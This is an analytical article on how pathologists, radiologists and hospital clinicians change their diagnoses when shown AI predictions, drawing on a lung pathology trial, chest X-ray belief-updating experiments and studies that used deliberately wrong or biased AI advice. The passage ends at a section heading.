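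### Four tasks, each case read twice

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports the trial, held at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China, which had also supplied slides for training the AI. Each pathologist read every case once with the AI and once without it, with a four-week washout in between, for a total of 5,264 pairs of readings. Four of the eight pathologists, chosen at random, started with the AI. The pathologists had no time limit for any case. In the assisted readings, they saw only the AI's predicted diagnosis, without a probability or a map of the regions that led to it.

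The cases covered four tasks. One used frozen sections, slices of tissue frozen and cut during an operation so the surgeon gets an answer within about 20 minutes. For that task, the researchers chose cases in which the original pathologist had expressed doubt.

| Task | Cases | Accuracy without AI (%) | Accuracy with AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy: lung cancer or spread from another organ | 129 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
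| Frozen section: benign or malignant | 99 | 76.8 | 88.0 | 98.0 |
| Removed tumour: which of two lung cancer types | 270 | 90.1 | 95.1 | 98.9 |
| Removed tumour: organ where the cancer began | 160 | 78.4 | 90.1 | 95.6 |
| All | 658 | 83.2 | 91.7 | 97.7 |

The pathologists were clearly more accurate with the AI than without it in every task, but they did not outperform the AI alone in any of them. Overall, the AI alone was six points more accurate than the pathologists who used it.

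The AI's developers ran the trial. Six of the eight pathologists are co-authors of the paper, and one of the six helped design the study and analyse the results. The paper describes the pathologists as blinded to the study's hypotheses, which is very unlikely to be true of the one who helped design it. Pathologists who worked on an AI may also trust it more than others would, so the trial may overstate how readily pathologists accept its advice, whether right or wrong.

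The published design also differs from a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025). In that entry, the researchers divide the slides equally among the AI, pathologists working alone and pathologists with AI, and their main measure is AUC. The entry covers several studies and may be out of date. The researchers devised their classification of lost and corrected diagnoses after the fact, so those results are exploratory.

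### 477 diagnoses recovered, 32 lost

The paper counts 4,327 readings in which a correct diagnosis stayed correct, 477 in which a wrong diagnosis was corrected and 32 in which a correct one became wrong. Accuracy calculated from these counts is 91.3% with AI and 82.8% without, slightly below the reported figures. The difference comes from 22 readings, listed separately, in which the pathologist was right with and without AI although the AI was wrong. Including them brings the number of diagnoses that stayed correct to 4,349.

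| | Assisted diagnosis right | Assisted diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided diagnosis right** | 4,349 | 32 (lost) |
| **Unaided diagnosis wrong** | 477 (recovered) | 406 |

The pathologists got about 15 diagnoses right only with the AI for every one they got right only without it. The paper calls the 32 diagnoses of the second kind "accuracy loss after AI", but half the pathologists read with the AI first, so they got these diagnoses wrong with it and then right without it four weeks later.

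The AI's prediction was correct in 20 of the 32 losses, so bad advice can't explain those 20. They are more likely to be slips, or borderline cases that the same person judges differently on different days. Nine of them were among the easiest third of cases for the pathologists, where the AI made no mistakes. The pathologists also recovered seven diagnoses in that third, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

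Pathologists' ordinary inconsistency also turns some wrong answers into right ones, so the AI did not cause all 477 recoveries. The AI's prediction was wrong in four of them, and the number of chance recoveries among the other 473 is unknown because nobody read the cases twice without AI. The evidence for the average benefit is stronger. In the first period, before anyone had seen a case twice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high for pathologists with AI as for those without, after adjustment for experience. The estimate for the whole trial was 2.3.

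Inconsistency also complicates the paper's finding that the AI helped most on difficult cases. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 80.1% on the hardest third of cases, but the researchers measured difficulty by how many of the eight pathologists got a case wrong unaided. Some cases were in that third partly because several pathologists happened to make mistakes on them, so, as in the tumour-cell experiment, some of the improvement would have appeared even if they had reread the cases without the AI.

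### When the AI's prediction was wrong

The AI's displayed prediction disagreed with the reference standard in 15 cases. Eight people read each of these cases with AI assistance, for a total of 120 readings. The assisted diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of these readings and was correct in 26. In the remaining one, the pathologist gave a different wrong answer.

The paper treats all 93 matches as adoptions of the AI's error, a rate of 77.5%, but in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Three of the four tasks have only two possible answers, so a pathologist who repeats her own mistake on one of them will match the AI whenever it is also wrong. By confirming some of these mistakes, the AI may have kept pathologists from correcting them, but the matches alone cannot establish that.

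The other 12 matches are harmful switches. In 22 further readings, the pathologist was right unaided and stayed right despite the wrong prediction. Wrong advice could therefore have overturned a correct diagnosis in 34 readings, and it did so in 12.

| Readings counted | Number | Share with a harmful switch |
|---|---|---|
| All assisted readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings with a wrong prediction | 120 | 10% |
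| Wrong prediction, pathologist right unaided | 34 | 35% |

The 0.2% is about one-thirtieth of the 7% in the tumour-cell experiment, but the lung pathologists rarely received bad advice. When they did, there were also fewer correct diagnoses for it to overturn. The pathologists were right unaided in 34 of the 120 readings, but would have been right in about 100 if their errors had been independent of the AI's.

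The 35% figure is rough. If the 34 readings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, but the readings come from at most 15 cases, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The pathologists gave up four of six correct diagnoses when distinguishing the two types of lung cancer, but none of three on frozen sections.

It may also overstate the AI's influence. Only 28% of the unaided diagnoses on the 15 cases were correct, so a pathologist who got one right may have been close to guessing and might well have answered differently at a second reading without any advice. The 20 losses that occurred when the AI was right are a poor guide to how often such changes happen without advice, because seeing a correct prediction would have stopped many pathologists from changing a correct answer.

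The pathologists distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. When the AI was right and they had been wrong unaided, they ended up with the correct answer in 473 of 797 readings, or 59%. This rate and the 35% for wrong advice are well above the 34% and 20%, respectively, in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, though the lung figures include some changes that had nothing to do with the AI. In the other 324 readings, the pathologists remained wrong despite a correct prediction. Those missed corrections reduced accuracy far more than the 12 harmful switches did, and are the main reason the AI alone did better.

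### Seniority and the AI's confidence

All eight pathologists were more accurate with the AI. The four juniors, who had less than five years of experience in chest pathology, improved by 12.5 percentage points on average, from about 75.6% to 88.2%. The four seniors improved by 4.4 points, from about 90.9% to 95.2%. The error rate fell by roughly half in both groups, so the juniors gained more mainly because they had more errors to correct. Even with the AI, the juniors were less accurate than the seniors were without it.

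Only one assisted pathologist did better than the AI in any task, a senior who got 98 of the 99 frozen sections right, one more than the AI. The paper doesn't break down the abandoned correct diagnoses by seniority, so it is unknown whether juniors gave them up more readily.

The researchers also sorted the cases by the probability that the AI had assigned to its own prediction, which the pathologists did not see.

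| AI's confidence | Cases | AI alone (%) | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 242 | 93.8 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Middle | 209 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| High | 207 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 95.5 |

All of the AI's wrong predictions and all 12 harmful switches were in the low-confidence group. But the AI was right on 227 of the 242 cases in that group, and it helped the pathologists more there than in the other groups. Hiding the low-confidence predictions would have prevented the harmful switches, but it would also have removed a ten-point gain on more than a third of the cases. The researchers formed the groups after the trial, so in another set of cases the errors and harmful switches might not all fall in the low-confidence group.

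### A higher error rate at another hospital

The rate of harmful switches is the AI's error rate, times the share of its errors on which the pathologist is right unaided, times the rate at which pathologists adopt wrong advice. In the trial, this was 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 0.2%. The first two factors could both be higher at another hospital.

A revision of the trial's data illustrates this. An earlier version of the analysis covered 616 cases and included no biopsies that the AI got wrong. The later version has 21 more biopsies, and the AI got three of its biopsy cases wrong. Harmful switches rose from seven to 12, and all five additional ones were on biopsies. Unaided, the pathologists had been right in 16 of the 24 readings of those three cases, compared with 18 of the 96 readings of the other 12 cases that the AI got wrong. Three errors on cases that most pathologists could diagnose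 therefore added five harmful switches, nearly as many as the seven from the other 12 errors.

The next table shows what would happen if the AI made more errors but the pathologists' unaided accuracy and both take-up rates stayed as they were in the trial. In some rows, the unaided pathologists are right on 28% of the cases the AI gets wrong, as in the trial. In the others, they are right on 83% of those cases, which is their average over all cases and what it would be if their errors were independent of the AI's. The figures are per 10,000 readings and leave out changes unrelated to the AI.

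| AI's error rate | Pathologist right when AI is wrong | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (trial) | 28% | 899 | 23 | +876 |
| 10% | 28% | 570 | 100 | +470 |
| 10% | 83% | 896 | 294 | +602 |
| 20% | 28% | 145 | 200 | −55 |
| 20% | 83% | 796 | 587 | +209 |

If the AI erred on 10% of cases, independently of the pathologists' errors, harmful switches would be 13 times as common as in the trial, but the pathologists would still gain six points on average. The fourth row shows a net loss because the AI fails on most of the cases that the pathologists get wrong.

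Independent errors are a real possibility at a new hospital, because a change in staining or scanning can mislead an AI without making the tissue harder for a pathologist to read. Tests of PulmoFoundation on slides from elsewhere gave mixed results. On removed tumours, its AUC for telling lung cancer from cancer that had spread from another organ was 0.989 at Nanfang but 0.902 and 0.869 at two other hospitals. Its AUC for distinguishing the two types of lung cancer was higher on outside slides than at Nanfang. Across 19 such comparisons, some of them on tasks outside the trial, the AUC fell in 7 and rose in 12. AUC doesn't translate directly into an error rate, so these results can't show which row of the table a given hospital would resemble.

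The table also assumes that pathologists would keep accepting wrong advice at the same rate. They might become more cautious after noticing several mistakes, but they would need some way to notice them. In the trial, nobody learned the correct diagnoses until both rounds were over.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that was wrong more often. In this French study, eight pathologists graded 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The four possible grades ranged from normal tissue to invasive cancer. The AI misgraded about a third of the slides and missed six of the 39 cancers. The pathologists still found more of the cancers with its help (88.8%) than without it (82.7%).

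The pathologists missed a cancer in 35 of the 312 assisted readings of cancer slides, and in 19 of the 35 the AI had missed it too. Apparently, five of those 19 were cancers that the same pathologist had found unaided. That would be 1.6% of the cancer readings, about seven times the rate of harmful switches in the lung trial, though the two studies count different kinds of cases. As in the lung trial, most of the pathologists who shared the AI's error had also made a mistake when reading unaided.

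Unlike the lung pathologists, the French ones could see the AI's confidence levels. Its predictions on all six missed cancers were marked as low-confidence. Two of the less experienced pathologists still followed predictions of normal tissue or mild abnormality on slides where they had found the cancer unaided, even though they had a written guide and a video tutorial on the system. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but did not test one.

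## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI probabilities

In both pathology experiments, AI predictions brought the doctors closer to the right answer on average. Agarwal and colleagues found no average gain among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The predictions improved accuracy on some X-rays and reduced it about as much on others. The researchers attribute the reductions mainly to radiologists mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as new evidence, even though it came from the same image they had read themselves.

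### Four versions of the task

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI, CheXpert, is a neural network that researchers trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It gives a probability for each condition it covers, based on the image alone. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, temperature, pulse and laboratory results. The history can help explain a white patch on the lung, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has no cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely.

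In the four conditions of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. For each possible diagnosis, they used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it. Unless they had ruled the diagnosis out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad diagnoses, airspace opacity (something other than air fills part of the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (the heart or the middle of the chest looks abnormal).

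The experiment combined three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients under each condition, no repeats |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient under all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it |

Design 1 has the most radiologists, but it can't show how a radiologist's view of a particular X-ray changed. Design 2 can, as long as the radiologists forget what the AI predicted in an earlier session. They apparently did, because their later unaided answers did not shift towards the AI's earlier predictions. Design 3 does not depend on forgetting, but it mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of looking at the X-ray a second time.

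Most chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, to assess every patient from the X-ray and the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of the five radiologists' probabilities for it was above 50%. This panel is the reference standard, so "accurate" here means "in agreement with the panel".

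Most participants worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for US hospitals. Those in the second design worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same images. Some could win $120 for accurate answers, but this made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

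The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' assessments reached 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. The assessments and the predictions therefore each contained information that the other lacked. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports the same for a different collection of chest X-rays, where each of five image models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and the reports added information to each model.

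Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions achieved none of this potential gain. Their own probabilities ended up about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the panel's verdict. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, scored as 0 or 100. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. Adding the AI's predictions changed it by +0.3 points (margin of error about ±0.8), while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points.

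The AI's effect was far from zero on many individual X-rays. The radiologists' error fell when the AI put the probability of a condition close to 0% and rose when it gave a middling probability. The predictions also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure without AI, and less accurate when they had been confident that the condition was absent. Radiologists who were confident a condition was absent were usually right, because the panel found each of the two conditions in only about 15% of patients.

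The second comparison probably exaggerates both effects, because it sorts readings by the radiologists' own unaided answers. As in the lung trial, some of the change comes from the readers' ordinary inconsistency. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that uncertain predictions did harm.

An uncertain prediction may contain little information, but that doesn't explain the harm, because a radiologist could disregard the prediction. Someone who weighs all her evidence correctly can't become less accurate on average by receiving more of it.

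### How radiologists weighed the AI's evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their belief-updating model to 11,420 pairs of judgements from the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without AI. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then be added together. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has +2.2. The estimated formula is

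log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

Correct reasoning would make both weights 1, so the gap between them shows the size of the radiologists' automation neglect.

The radiologists also made a mistake in working out the value of the AI's evidence, which depends on what a radiologist already knows from her own reading. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the correct value by training a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's output together, then subtracting what her own probability already implied. In an earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, they used a different type of machine-learning model for this step and reached the same conclusions.

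A simpler calculation ignores the radiologist's reading and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate (the share of all patients who have the condition) from the log-odds of the AI's probability. This would be correct if the AI and the radiologist had independent evidence, but they look at the same image. Even among patients without the condition, radiologists working alone gave higher probabilities to those for whom the AI's prediction was higher. Treating the evidence as independent anyway is called signal dependence neglect.

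A hypothetical case shows how the mistake works. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, thinks it is probably harmless and puts the probability of disease at 10%. The AI then gives 45%. By itself, this would be strong evidence of disease because it is far above the base rate, raising the log-odds by 2.0, from −2.2 to −0.2. However, the AI has probably reacted to the same shadow, which she has already taken into account. Suppose also that when she gives 10% to a patient who does have the condition, the AI usually gives much more than 45%. The AI's 45% is then weak evidence against disease, and the correct update lowers her log-odds by 0.3.

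| | Radiologist in the model | Underweights the AI, no other error | Reasons correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own log-odds, after weighting | 0.88 × −2.20 = −1.93 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| AI's evidence, after weighting | 0.26 × 2.00 = +0.52 | 0.26 × −0.30 = −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Total | −1.41 | −2.28 | −2.50 |
| Final probability | 20% | 9% | 8% |

The radiologist in the model doubles her probability when she should have lowered it a little. Most of the increase comes from counting the shadow twice. The rest comes from the weight of 0.88 on her own evidence, which would have raised her probability from 10% to about 13% without any evidence from the AI.

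An increase like this can overturn a correct decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the follow-up recommendations that the median radiologist considers a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, and so recommends follow-up once the probability exceeds about one third. In the model, a radiologist who initially estimates 25% and sees the same AI output would raise the estimate to 39% and recommend follow-up, although the correct probability is about 20%. This is a harmful switch if the patient is healthy.

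Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist less accurate on average. If she uses the right evidence but gives it a weight between 0 and 1, she adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. If this adjustment crosses the threshold for follow-up, the full adjustment would have crossed it too, so her new decision is the one she should have made. She may still abandon a correct diagnosis in a particular patient, but over many patients with the same evidence, the change does more good than harm. The proof assumes that she gives her own evidence a weight of exactly 1. The result doesn't hold under signal dependence neglect, because the evidence she uses can point in the wrong direction, and then even a small weight moves her away from the truth.

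Agarwal and colleagues compared the model with two others in which radiologists allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The model that ignores the overlap fitted the data much better, with a misfit score of 3 against 32 and 29. It was also the only model in which, as in the data, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. Correct reasoning would have lowered them.

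In another test, the researchers grouped the readings by how the simpler calculation of the AI's evidence compared with the correct one. The table shows how many points radiologists' error changed when they saw the AI's prediction.

| Simpler calculation points | Share of readings | Observed | Predicted with both mistakes | Predicted with underweighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
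| The right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to only +0.2 points because the large gains and losses nearly cancel. The model with both mistakes correctly predicts the direction of the change in every row, whereas underweighting alone would have produced gains in every row. But the model predicts the size of the changes poorly, especially the 9.5-point improvement. Because the grouping depends on the radiologists' unaided answers, some of the observed change may again be ordinary inconsistency.

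The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 were calculated from the radiologists' percentages at face value, but when a radiologist says 30%, the panel might find the condition in only 15% of such patients. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided percentages for this, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted better than the other two, although all three fitted worse than before.

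Radiologists might also have misunderstood the AI's numbers. In the first design, the AI's average prediction was about 31%, while the panel found each of the two main conditions in roughly 15% of patients. If that average refers to the same two conditions, the AI's probabilities were about twice as high as they should have been. A radiologist who took them at face value would raise her own probability too often, even if she understood that she and the AI had seen the same image. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the participants reasoned badly or reasoned well but misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant.

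### Who became more accurate

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. A hospital that could identify them in advance could show the predictions only to them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for ways to identify such radiologists among 140 of the participants, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. It measured error as the distance from the panel's average probability rather than from its yes-or-no verdict. The AI's average effect on each radiologist ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

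Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology nor earlier use of AI tools reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from AI help, and a formula combining all three did no better.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict the gain either, which is more surprising, since weaker readers have more errors for the AI to correct. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on others, the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance. A simpler analysis suggests that readers improve by about 0.36 points more for every extra point of unaided error, but Yu and colleagues show that ordinary inconsistency in the readers' performance largely produces this relation. This problem does not affect the lung trial's finding that junior pathologists gained more, because that trial grouped pathologists by years of experience, not by unaided results.

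The AI's error was a better predictor of the effect. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which happened in only 371 readings, their error rose by 16.8. Probabilities that were too high were more harmful than those that were too low. An AI prediction 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but one that was too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7. Yu and colleagues caution that these relationships may not be purely causal, since the X-rays an AI gets wrong may also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid that problem by deliberately assigning wrong predictions to some of the images.

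*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) did find traits that went with larger gains. It covers all 227 radiologists and the same 15 findings, but it turns every probability into a yes-or-no diagnosis, with "yes" meaning above 50%. It also adds a measure of calibration, the gap between how confident a radiologist is on average and how often she is right. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if her average confidence is 91%, and overconfident by nine points if it is 99%.

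Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate unaided gained more from the AI, by 0.69 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much radiologists typically differ from one another). Among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more, by 0.49 points for each standard deviation. When Martin looked at accuracy alone, its relation to the gain was half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Calibration alone had no relation to the gain. This pattern would arise if accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. Their accuracy would leave them less to gain from the AI, but their calibration would help them use it better, so looking at either trait alone would partly hide its effect.

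The evidence that radiologists who know how often they are wrong also know when to listen to advice is still thin, though the idea makes sense. The 95% confidence interval for calibration runs from 0.06 to 0.93 points. The relation was not statistically significant in the first or second design alone, with another common measure of calibration, or in a group of 140 radiologists meant to match the one that Yu and colleagues studied. Yu and colleagues may therefore have reached different conclusions partly because their sample was smaller, as well as because they used a different measure of accuracy and looked at skill without calibration. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and had co-authored the earlier study that first reported the pattern, in which participants guessed people's ages from photographs.

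Martin also reports an average gain. Yes-or-no accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, which is about one fewer error in every 19. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement in the same experiment because they measured how far off each probability was. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease in two healthy patients at 52% and 10% without AI, and at 48% and 20% with it. With AI, she gets both yes-or-no answers right instead of one, since 48% counts as "no". But her average error rises from 31 to 34 points, because her estimate for the second patient worsens by more than her estimate for the first improves.

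The number of findings does not explain the difference, because the average error still did not improve when Agarwal and colleagues extended their analysis to 13 findings. The two results are compatible, since yes-or-no scoring does not count an unjustified rise in probability from 10% to 20%, which could worry a treating doctor, and probability scoring gives no extra weight to a change that reverses the diagnosis. Martin's 0.52-point gain also includes results from the third design, where some of the gain could come from the second look.

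### Giving each case to the radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists use the AI's predictions badly, a hospital might do better not to show them the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction alone to calculate which of three options was best for each case. The AI could make the diagnosis, or a radiologist could make it with or without seeing the prediction. They assumed that the AI costs nothing and the radiologist costs $10 per patient, whether or not she sees the prediction, and tried a wide range of values for the cost of a missed diagnosis.

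For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, the best policy leaves almost every case to the AI. As misses become more expensive, the policy sends more cases to radiologists, up to about 51%, and in most of those the radiologist does not see the AI's prediction. The AI alone reads the cases in which it is confident that the condition is absent. Seeing its predictions helped radiologists in these cases, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Where the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should work mainly "next to as opposed to with AI".

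The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the policy would change a lot, showing them the AI's prediction in a large share of cases once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist's reading would not change the decision in those cases.

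In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz argues against replacing radiologists merely because an AI finds more. If an AI detected 95% of lung nodules and radiologists 90%, he says, the radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed. The X-ray data support the idea that radiologists and the AI detect different things, since the statistical combination of the two was more accurate than the AI alone. But the data also show that a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction may lose more accuracy than she adds, even if she has different information.

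The policy would be harder to apply in a hospital than in the calculation, which considers one condition at a time. An X-ray can show several conditions, and an AI that confidently rules out airspace opacity may be uncertain about the heart. A radiologist would then have to look at the image anyway, which would remove much of the saving. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases on which the AI was uncertain. Hospitals have other ways to divide the work, such as combining judgements that the radiologist and the AI make separately.

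### A newer AI, a different standard and more practice

CheXpert is now seven years old, and a better AI would give fewer of the uncertain predictions that did harm. According to a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), whether radiologists assisted by a better AI would be the best option depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs. In the model, advice improves decisions only if the new information it adds is worth more than the mistakes people make in using it. The model assumes that people treat the advice as independent of their own evidence.

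- With little overlap, people benefit even from a weak AI.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse and a stronger one makes them better.
- With a lot of overlap, advice is never the best option. The expert should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace her.

In all three situations, a sufficiently accurate AI does best alone, unless people get better at using its advice. A newer AI could therefore improve radiologists' performance overall, which the AI in the chest X-ray experiment did not, but it could also strengthen the argument for leaving cases to the AI.

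Experiments with newer systems do not always test AI that is better at reading images. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from a language model. In the high-accuracy version, GPT-5 used clinical data and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, so its advice rested partly on what a human expert had already noticed.

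The claim that the AI beat most of the radiologists also depends on using the panel as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average opinion of the other participants, the AI was better than only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. That standard favours the radiologists because it comes from their own colleagues, but the panel's five specialists can also be wrong. If the AI was no better than an average radiologist, the argument for letting it decide alone is weaker. The average effect of the AI's predictions also depends on the standard, though none of the alternatives shows a large benefit. For radiologists without the clinical history, the effect ranges from a 0.6-point reduction in error, measured against the panel's average probability, to a 1.9-point increase, measured against other participants who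 had seen only the X-ray.

The participants had little practice with this AI. They read about its accuracy, watched a video, saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before. More exposure alone does not seem to help, because in the second design the AI's average effect was about the same in all four sessions. Agarwal and colleagues did not test feedback on mistakes or training in when to discount a prediction. Their estimates imply that correct reasoning would have cut the average error by nearly eight points, about a third, though part of that would come from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities rather than from better use of the AI.

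## Doctors given deliberately wrong advice on mammograms and chest X-rays

Researchers test the effect of wrong advice on doctors in different ways. Some write the advice themselves and present it as an AI's, some deliberately bias a model, and some select images that a commercial product misread. Doctors in these experiments were usually much less accurate when the advice was wrong. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test, and only some of them recorded how the doctors read the images without AI.

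### Mammograms rated with an invented AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which sorts breast findings by how suspicious they are. Category 1 means that nothing is abnormal, 2 that a finding is harmless, and 3 that it is probably harmless but needs another scan within months. Category 4 means that a finding is suspicious enough for a biopsy, and 5 that it is very likely cancer.

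With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the right category. The details of the three groups come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Average experience of mammography | Right with correct suggestion (%) | Right with wrong suggestion (%) |
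|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The 60-point gap for the inexperienced readers combines what they gained from correct suggestions with what they lost to wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment read a mammogram without a suggestion, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap can't be read as a rate of harmful switches. If these readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly by themselves, the correct suggestions added 30 points and the wrong ones took away 30. If they would have rated three-quarters correctly, the correct suggestions added only 5 points and the wrong ones took away 55.

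Readers also saw the correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be hard, and the inexperienced readers would have got only 30% of them right without advice, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

The difference between the groups is easier to interpret, since all the radiologists rated the same mammograms with the same suggestions. But the very experienced readers may have done better than the others when the suggestions were wrong because they resisted them, because they would have been right more often anyway, or both. The groups' similar scores with correct suggestions don't show that they were equally skilled, since the suggestions supplied the right answer. The very experienced group also had only five readers.

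Wrong suggestions that were too high swayed the inexperienced readers most. Their average score on the researchers' measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups. Ratings that are too high would lead to extra scans and biopsies rather than missed cancers.

Even the inexperienced readers did not always copy the AI. If the percentages in the table refer to the 40 later mammograms, these readers rated about 62% correctly, but would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and lost more accuracy this way than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. The very experienced readers scored about 71%, roughly the same as they would have by copying.

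In a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests safeguards, including showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system produces its results. Several other experiments have tested whether doctors catch more errors when the AI's advice comes with an explanation.

### A biased AI with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rather than radiologists. The participants reviewed information about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause. Each participant first assessed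 two patients without AI as a baseline, then six with AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 231 participants saw only the predictions, and 226 also saw explanations based on the image.

Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. A systematically biased model makes the same kind of error for a certain kind of patient, such as predicting pneumonia too often in the elderly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results.

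| | Accuracy (%) | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0 | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9 | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | 61.7 | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9 | −9.1 |

When the AI was biased, explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that participants had lost, and that difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that two-thirds of participants did not know an AI could be biased by patients' characteristics, so they had no particular reason to look for signs of bias.

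This experiment is more informative than the mammography one because it has a baseline, which shows that biased predictions reduced accuracy about four times as much as standard ones improved it. At those rates, an AI without explanations would leave average accuracy unchanged if about 20% of its predictions were biased, and would improve it if fewer were. However, the participants assessed different patients with and without AI, so the experiment can't show which individual diagnoses they gave up.

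### A box on the image or a similar case

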